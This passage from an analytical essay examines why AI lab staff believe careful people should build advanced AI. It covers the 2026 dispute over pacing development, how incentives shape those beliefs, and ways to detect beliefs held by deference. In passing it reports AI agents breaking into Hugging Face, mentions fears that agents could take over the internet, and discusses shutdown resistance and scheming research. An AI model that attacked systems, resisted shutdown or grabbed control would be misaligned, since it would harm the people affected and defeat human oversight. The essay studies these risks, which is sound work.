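Some employees seem to accept the first premise without having worked it out for themselves. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people had accepted that the race was happening and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible. Bengio quotes him with approval. Such an atmosphere could work like an information cascade, with each employee staying because capable colleagues have stayed. But one former employee's description doesn't show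 how common this is, and people can also feel resigned because they have thought hard and found no way out.

### The dispute over pacing

During 2026, many people at the labs came to think the race was moving too fast. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers, who included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

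The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. In a comment on the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The signatories accepted the first premise for a company acting alone but treated the pace of the whole industry as something people could change. In 2011 Legg had worried that companies and governments might start an arms race if they began to panic secretly about AI.

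In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for AI's abilities to improve more slowly because AI was speeding up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the entire internet.

He also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023, when the idea first attracted wide attention. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so using them to solve alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models are much better research subjects, and he thinks an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the danger. This is Legg's chicken-and-egg argument, used to support slowing down. Although a slowdown in 2023 would have been less useful to alignment researchers, governments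 could have used the time to develop the coordination tools that the employees said were still missing three years later.

Bengio wanted a stronger response. In October he told the researchers he had trained, and those who had learned from his work, that they should leave the frontier companies if they truly prioritised safety. He rejected the claim that America must build the technology before China, as well as each American company's claim that only it would use the technology morally. He thought no company or country was ready to build such AI safely. He conceded that people inside the labs have far more information and resources, which is the third premise applied to an individual's career. But he could offer an alternative, because his nonprofit, LawZero, had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. This means he was recruiting as well as criticising,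 but it also shows that safety researchers can find serious money outside the frontier companies.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" when companies are so close together. A commenter, RogerDearnaley, added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work.

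Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the six-week delay and found that it pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think this is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small largely because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, so the company can start training in January with better methods than it had in November.

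They expected more from a rule that makes companies wait before using a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days, and Amodei wants a law that requires perhaps 60 to 90. These are the forecasters' median estimates:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout the acceleration | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
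| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates are highly uncertain, and those for the longer wait generously assume that companies apply it to every small improvement in a model.

Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland and the other forecasters would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

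Much of the disagreement is about how long safety will take. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small and that a year or two would help a great deal. The forecasters think it will take many years to make the risks that small. Even Amodei's year or two is longer than the 6 to 12 months by which he thinks America usually leads China. The American companies could take that long and stay ahead only if China slowed down too, either under an agreement or because of export controls on chips, both of which Amodei supports.

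### Whether incentives explain the belief

Labs might believe that careful people should build AI even if Yudkowsky and Bostrom had never written about it, because selection can produce that belief without anyone being dishonest. People who reject the idea don't found frontier labs, and investors don't fund companies that refuse to build anything. Employees who come to reject it, as Coxon and Benton did, tend to leave. Those who remain have well-paid, prestigious work and an explanation of why it is also good for the world.

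Karpf makes a version of this case against Amodei. He thinks Amodei is sincere, but notes that the September essay came out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and talking of a $30 trillion market. In his view, the essay's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make the whole industry adopt testing that the company already does. Karpf writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Bengio describes the same pressure in himself. For years he played down colleagues' warnings, believing "what I needed to believe" so that he could continue the work he loved. He was a professor at the time, so the motive doesn't have to be financial.

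The Manhattan Project, whose name Altman borrowed, gives this explanation some historical support. Many physicists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Almost all of them kept working after it became clear that Germany would not. Joseph Rotblat, who left in late 1944, was a rare exception. People can evidently conclude "better us than them" without reading anything about superintelligence, and continue the work after their original reason for it has gone.

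The early emails suggest that status and rivalry explain OpenAI's beginnings better than money alone. Altman wanted someone other than Google to be first, and Musk told the new team that they were "outmanned and outgunned" but had right on their side. In early 2016, OpenAI was offering new researchers a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus, while one person it hoped to hire was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook.

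We can separate the influence of argument from that of incentives only where the two would lead a company to act differently. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer rival and help it was such a case, because keeping it could have meant giving up everything the company had. OpenAI was still citing the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Euronews (2026) reported that in April 2026 OpenAI published new principles under which it would no longer step aside. By September, in Karpf's judgement, Anthropic was winning the race. A company guided by incentives would drop the promise once a rival could plausibly trigger it. But Altman also had an argument for the change. He compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and concluded that nobody should hold it and that companies should share the technology broadly. He had told Musk in June 2015 that a "distributed"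 future seemed safest, so he didn't invent this view to justify breaking the promise.

Anthropic's six-week delay points the other way. It was a real sacrifice, because rivals are only a few months behind and Anthropic had just filed to list its shares. The delay has little effect on when dangerous AI arrives, which matters for judging whether pacing works but much less for judging Amodei's motives. However, a reputation for caution may help Anthropic with recruits, customers and regulators, as Amodei's own theory predicts, so the company could have delayed partly for its own benefit.

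Better evidence would come from what researchers believed before they had anything to gain. Someone could survey safety researchers before any lab offers them a job, asking whether careful people should build AI, and repeat the survey two years later. If those who joined a lab had become more likely to say yes, while similar researchers who narrowly missed getting a job there had not, working there probably changed their minds. If the two groups had differed from the start, selection would be the better explanation.

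Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But in 2023 Anthropic warned that the worst situations might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. If Anthropic and other companies named in advance the findings that would make them stop, outsiders could check whether they kept their word.

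## How a field can detect beliefs held by deference

Two lab employees may both expect a very capable AI to resist shutdown, one because the argument persuaded them and the other because Bostrom expects it. To tell such people apart, researchers can trace a claim back to its evidence, check whether people reached it independently, hide who made an argument, measure whether arguments change minds, and ask people for their reasons. Each method can mislead when used alone, and most of the best examples come from outside AI.

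### Tracing a claim to its evidence

A researcher can trace a claim by collecting the papers that state it, recording what they cite as support, and following the citations back to data. Greenberg (2009) did this in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* for a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many specialists thought that beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in these patients' muscle fibres and injures them.

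Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim, linked by 675 citations. Four papers with supportive data, all from one laboratory, had become authorities. Another six contained data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of those six, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients between them. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical muscle sample contains thousands. Of the 214 citations to these ten papers, 94% went to the four supportive ones.

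Review articles, which summarise other people's work, made support for the amyloid claim look much larger than it was. If ten papers cite a review that cites four data papers, they create 40 new chains of citation without adding any data. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations of the claim grew sevenfold, while supportive chains grew 777-fold. 95% of all the chains passed through four reviews by a single research group.

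Some authors also misreported their sources. Three papers cited a study as confirming the claim, although its authors had found none of the relevant proteins in three of their five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Another paper stated as fact that the deposits come first, citing researchers who had suggested only that they "may represent early changes".

Greenberg then simulated a literature in which everyone who cited supportive data also cited the contrary data available at the time. Five of the six contrary papers became authorities too. Selective citation was therefore enough to produce the imbalance, though the simulation doesn't explain why authors were selective. They may have thought the contrary studies were weak, but Greenberg found no paper that criticised those studies. Greenberg extracted the citations himself, and a colleague checked 17% of the papers.

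Claims about superintelligence usually rest on arguments instead of data, so tracing a claim through its citations would usually lead to an argument. Readers who trace one back to Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* can judge the argument for themselves, and they can also check whether later writers made the claim stronger. Omohundro and Bostrom, for example, both attached conditions to their claims about what AI systems would seek. If most people who cite them leave out these conditions, that would suggest they copied the conclusion without studying the argument.

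Tracing citations would miss beliefs that spread through conversation, and companies seldom cite sources for their strategies. It could also overstate deference, because people often cite a famous author out of courtesy for an idea they worked out themselves.

### Mapping who works with whom

Several papers from one laboratory support a claim less than the same number from separate teams, so it helps to know who works together. Roytburg and Miller mapped collaborations in AI safety and in AI ethics, which studies present harms such as discrimination. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, used keywords and a language model to select the relevant ones, and linked people who had written together.

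The study found that 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Chains of co-authors connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were shuffled at random. The divide is real, but these numbers suggest it is moderate. About half of the authors with at least two papers had also used vocabulary from both fields.

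Roytburg and Miller emphasise that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 53% when the labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration arises because some researchers have many co-authors.

A map of this kind is most useful for deciding whom to question. If nearly everyone in one cluster accepts a claim that most people in another reject, researchers could compare the reasons each side gives. The map can't show what anyone believes, because people who never write together may read each other's work, and close collaborators may disagree. It also leaves out preprints and forums.

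### Looking for independent arrival

To check whether people reached a conclusion independently, a historian can find out when each person first stated it, what they had read by then and what reasoning led them to it. Unusual details that they share are especially useful evidence. Two people might independently conclude that an AI with a harmless goal could be dangerous, but if both illustrate it with paperclips, at least one of them has probably come across Bostrom's example.

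Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, quotes Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that, as machines become more capable, the catastrophe of "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer". Wiener can't have taken this idea from Good, who published his argument five years later, or from Yudkowsky, who wasn't born yet, but they could have taken it from him. Wang traces today's concern with existential risk back to the transhumanists and to cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things that Wiener helped to found. Wiener's warning therefore shows that someone could fear machines without the influence of Yudkowsky's circle, but it may be the source of the circle's view rather than independent support for it.

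Hinton and Bengio are a better example, because advances in language models seem to have changed their minds in 2023. Their changes of mind weren't completely independent, since Bengio says colleagues had warned him earlier, and the two men may have influenced each other.

In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Its agreement with Bostrom and Yudkowsky adds an independent opinion only to the extent that the essay draws on separate reasoning or evidence, such as tests of Chinese models. A party journal has no obvious reason to defer to either of them, but "intelligence explosion" is Good's phrase, and the idea could have reached the journal through translated books, statements by American labs, or Hinton and Bengio.

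Even a suspicion of copying greatly reduces the value of a second opinion. Suppose two people each judge such claims correctly 70% of the time, and the first accepts a claim. If the second accepts it independently, the odds that it is true rise by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or 2.3. If there is a 50% chance that the second person simply copied the first, the factor is:

(0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.85 / 0.65 ≈ 1.3

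Independent agreement can also be misleading, because people who have never met may make the same mistake. Hinton and Bengio had similar training and saw the same chatbots. If the chatbots gave a false impression of how fast AI would improve, both could have been misled without copying anyone.

### Hiding the author's name

If readers judge the same text differently depending on who seems to have written it, the name must be affecting their judgement. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Nobel and novice*, using a real finance paper by two members of their team. One was Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and the other was Sabiou Inoua, a junior researcher at the same university with 42.

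A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. Some invitations named one of the authors, and Smith's name made people more willing to accept. The cleanest comparison therefore uses the reviewers whose invitations named nobody. They then saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name on the manuscript itself:

| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
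|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also thought the information was newer and the data supported the conclusions better. Smith would never learn who had reviewed the paper, so they had nothing to gain by flattering him. Huber and colleagues think many reviewers knew his earlier work and assumed this paper was good too.

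That assumption may be reasonable, since a Nobel laureate's papers are probably better than average. Nobody had an independent measure of the paper's quality, so we can't tell from the experiment whether Smith got too much credit or the anonymous version got too little. The experiment also used only one paper and one pair of names, and the names may have suggested nationality or ethnicity as well as fame. Still, the participants were trained and had the whole argument in front of them, which makes their situation much closer to that of AI researchers than the situations in the studies of Fijian villages or virtual arrowheads.

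The evidence from computer science itself is weaker. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers 21,535 articles from 71 leading conferences. Newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of its articles if reviewers could see authors' names. The analysis allowed for the conferences' size, age and reputation, but the conferences had chosen their own rules, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap.

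Letting authors decide whether to hide their names would spoil the test. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations*, which examines 156,015 submissions, found that when a publisher of physics journals encouraged authors to submit anonymously, more prestigious authors were less likely to do so. Reviewers who notice this pattern can guess that an anonymous paper is probably not by anyone famous.

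A similar trial would work for an argument about AI risk. An admired safety researcher and a doctoral student could write an essay together, perhaps on whether AI agents will seek resources. The essay would have to be new because many readers would recognise Bostrom's. Each machine-learning researcher in the trial would read it under the admired researcher's name, the student's name or no name, and estimate how likely its conclusion is before and after reading. Any extra shift under the admired name compared with the student's would measure deference, and if the shifts were equal, readers were probably responding to the text.

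An experimenter can also change what kind of speaker people think they are talking to. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes a study that did this because earlier participants knew they were talking to an AI, which might have seemed more neutral than a person. The conversations still reduced belief in conspiracy theories when people thought the AI was human, which suggests that the AI's arguments mattered even without any special trust in machines.

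### Measuring whether arguments change minds

Scott Alexander's *AI Persuasion Experiment* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) announced an unusually direct test of whether arguments about AI risk persuade people. More than 3,600 readers of his blog took part, each reading one of five essays assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that AI could be dangerous, and the fifth, a placebo, discussed whether we live in a simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written their essay.

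Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reported that readers' concern about AI risk was 0.5 points higher on a ten-point scale after reading an essay. About two-thirds of the effect remained after a month. All four essays did better than the placebo, but the differences among the four were too small to be significant.

Readers also rated separate steps of the argument. Their average rating of how likely a superintelligence was to turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8, and their rating of how likely a hostile one was to defeat humanity rose from 6.8 to 7.1. The essays emphasised different steps, but Alexander found little sign that any essay was more persuasive on particular ones. He suggested that people who became more worried in general may have raised all their estimates. If so, they were responding more to the overall message than to individual premises, but the data were too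 noisy to be sure.

A commenter asked whether the result would hold if someone "less beloved" than Alexander ran the experiment. The essays were anonymous, but everyone knew whose blog they were on, and some readers may have wanted to please him. Alexander had asked only half of them for a rating beforehand, so that the other half would have no earlier number to raise, and the two groups' results were similar. This removes one source of bias, but not the wish to please him. Also, 35% of participants did not return for the second survey, so the estimate of the lasting effect depends partly on who came back.

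A small shift can occur even when people take arguments seriously. About 60% of the readers already knew the debate fairly well, and someone who has already taken an argument into account has no reason to change their mind when they read it again.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, gave people much longer to persuade one another in its 2022 tournament on existential risks. AI experts worked with superforecasters, who have shown unusual skill at predicting events, and both had incentives to share persuasive arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the experts thought extinction from AI was much more likely than the superforecasters did, and that neither group persuaded the other much. Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the arguments and had too many other questions to study.

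The institute therefore ran a follow-up in April and May 2023, using an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It had 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31. These were their median estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

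| Group | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even the small change among the experts was only partly due to the debate. Six of them lowered their estimates, and three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

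The people the institute had recruited disagreed strongly and may have been harder to persuade than most. Stubbornness is also common among scientists generally. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of researchers who had worked with their opponents, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

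Rosenberg and colleagues also asked what would change participants' minds by 2030. For both groups, one of the most informative events was a change of mind among their own peers. This comes close to measuring deference directly. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly see such a change as a sign of important new information rather than simply conform. But participants were predicting their own behaviour, and may be wrong.

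The sceptics said that theoretical arguments rarely persuaded them but that demonstrations would, such as METR or a similar group finding that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the institute could now ask the same people again. The incident isn't exactly what the sceptics had in mind, but it is the kind of evidence they asked for. If their estimates haven't moved at all, they may be less open to evidence than they thought.

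People who resist an argument can also be wrong. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a 2025 follow-up found both groups in the tournament had badly underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that later happened.

The two groups in the later study did agree about one of the labs' assumptions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried expert gave 88%. Most of the sceptics were generalist forecasters with no special tie to AI safety, so this is better evidence of independent agreement than a survey of one community would be. However, both groups had read background material for the project, which could explain some of their agreement.

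### Asking people for their reasons

The easiest method is to ask people why they believe something, preferably before showing them any arguments. A good survey would ask them to explain the argument in their own words, give the strongest objection they know and name anyone they are relying on. Clarke and McCaffary's survey on AI timelines asked only whom people deferred to, so it could not measure how well they knew the arguments.

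Alexander asked his readers how familiar they were with the debate. Those who knew less tended to think AI risk was less important, with a correlation of 0.47. This could be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people read more about the subject. Readers with only a little familiarity became 0.8 points more concerned after reading an essay, not much more than the average increase of 0.5. This only weakly supports the idea that people are unconcerned because they haven't heard the arguments.

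A survey of experts can show how their training and working habits influence what they accept. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers on whether studies of human subjects produce useful evidence, and interviewed 17 of them. Technical researchers tended to value such studies less and worked with other disciplines less often. Bo and colleagues attribute the differences largely to incompatible ideas of good evidence and to unfamiliarity with the methods.

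A similar survey could ask lab employees to explain the cases for and against a hard takeoff. Those who could explain only one side might have deferred, or might not have encountered the other. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference, and about 71% of their participants worked in universities, so their results can't replace a survey of the labs.

Benson-Tilsen would like people to say whom they are deferring to without being asked. In *The problem of graceful deference*, he recommends saying "I think X, mainly because Yudkowsky thinks X". Listeners can then check whether Yudkowsky really thinks X and examine his reasons, instead of arguing with a vague consensus. Benson-Tilsen believes this would help with forecasts of AGI. He says that most resources for reducing existential risk now go to plans that assume AGI will arrive within a decade, and that fewer people have reached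 this view independently than it seems. If 20 people hold the view and 14 say they are relying on the other six, listeners have at most six separate opinions to examine.

Labelling which beliefs are held by deference would not satisfy Wei Dai, who wanted people to think for themselves, but it might have helped others notice how many people were relying on Yudkowsky.

A survey is likely to underestimate how common deference is, especially in a community that prizes independent thinking. People can only label the deference they recognise, and someone with a good technical argument, like Benson-Tilsen's for decision theory, may overlook their own. People may also hide deference if they expect others to look down on it.

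### Proposed norms for alignment research

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code of eight principles that journals, funders and labs could use to score research. One of the principles is independent verification. Navaie argues that alignment research needs stricter standards than most AI research because it has to show that a system will never do something. A success rate of 99.9% would be excellent for most purposes, but the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe.

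In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for good practice:

| Practice | Papers |
|---|---|
| Discussed remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 |
| Reported worst-case or adversarial results | 4 |
| Met the standard for transparency | 1 |
| Met the standard for complete reporting | 1 |
| Cited an independent check of the main claim | 0 |

The last result is important for deference, because without an independent check, everyone who cites a finding is trusting the original team.

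The pilot probably exaggerates the problem, because a paper announcing a new result can rarely cite replications of it, which usually come later. A fairer study would look for checks that appeared in the two or three years after each paper. Navaie also did all the coding alone, and calculates that finding none in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%. A larger study with at least 30 papers and a second coder is under way.

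Navaie recognises that teams may hesitate to adopt the code unless others do too, since the extra checks take time. The code applies to research claims, but many of the labs' assumptions come from charters, essays and forum posts. Checking papers on reward hacking more carefully would not settle whether careful people should build superintelligence.

### Is the field too insular?

AI safety researchers became isolated partly because, until recently, most academics dismissed their subject as "very fringe", as the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer. They built their own training programmes, forums and funding instead. Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI.

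This system is fast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compares to three years in other fields. Working with people one already knows is also easier. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers gave him for not publishing in ordinary machine-learning venues, one of which was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

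That answer worries a group of researchers quoted in Transformer. They compare studies of AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, with research on ape language from about fifty years ago. They think the ape researchers saw what they hoped to see, and that AI safety researchers could make the same mistake because a small, overlapping group of authors writes most of the papers on scheming. The critics take the danger seriously and want better evidence for it.

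Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, attributes the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a model, to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's interpretability teams recently decided to scale back their ambitions, which offers a way to test his claim. Someone could count how many researchers elsewhere then changed direction, and check whether they had reported disappointing results of their own beforehand. If many followed quickly without such results, that would support Hendrycks's claim.

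Joining mainstream academia would expose the field to people who don't share its assumptions, but those people might defer to different authorities. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, a famous author's name changed the recommendations even of established researchers. Transformer reports that overworked reviewers in computer science increasingly hand papers to ChatGPT. External review would help most if reviewers couldn't see the authors' names and had time to read the papers.

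Insularity also doesn't always push people towards fear of AI. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. People in a small community can also disagree sharply, as Dai and Benson-Tilsen did. Insularity limits which objections people hear, but it doesn't prove that they accept their leaders' answers.

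### A study of one lab assumption

Suppose a research team wants to know why lab employees believe that a very capable AI would resist being switched off. It could combine three methods, hiding the author, measuring persuasion and asking for reasons, in one online experiment with 200 employees:

1. Each participant estimates the probability that such an AI would resist, writes down their main reason and the best objection they know, and names anyone they are relying on.
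2. An admired safety researcher and a doctoral student write two short objections together. The good one points out that an AI whose goal ends with its current task gains little from staying on. The bad one claims that an AI has no reason to resist because it doesn't fear death. Omohundro's chess robot shows the mistake, since it resists in order to win more games.
3. Each participant reads one objection under one author's name, with both chosen at random.
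4. Participants estimate the probability again immediately and a month later.

Both authors write both objections, so neither byline is false. Before the study, independent philosophers confirm that one objection is much stronger than the other, and a small trial checks that the two are equally clear. Afterwards, the team explains the whole design to participants.

The table gives two invented sets of results, as the average fall in participants' estimates in percentage points:

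| What participants read | If they rely on argument | If they rely on deference |
|---|---|---|
| Good objection, admired author | 15 | 13 |
| Good objection, student | 14 | 3 |
| Bad objection, admired author | 3 | 12 |
| Bad objection, student | 2 | 2 |

In the argument column, the good objection lowers estimates by 12 points more than the bad one on average, while the admired name adds only one point to the drop. In the deference column, the admired name adds ten points and the quality of the objection adds only one. Real results would probably fall between the two columns, and the two differences would show how much each influence mattered.

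Each comparison has 100 people on either side. If individual changes vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, a common rule of thumb gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of eight points:

16 × 20² / 8² = 100 people per side

Paying each participant $100 would cost $20,000. Recruiting them would be harder, because labs might discourage employees from taking part and the most independent employees might be the most likely to volunteer.

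The written reasons would help the team interpret the numbers. Participants who had already thought of the good objection would probably change their views little after reading it, so the team should analyse them separately. If people who said they relied on nobody still responded strongly to the admired name, asking people directly about deference would miss much of it. If neither the name nor the quality of the objection made a difference, the belief might rest on other arguments, on recent tests of AI models, or on the incentives of working at a lab. The team could then repeat the experiment with similar researchers who work elsewhere.
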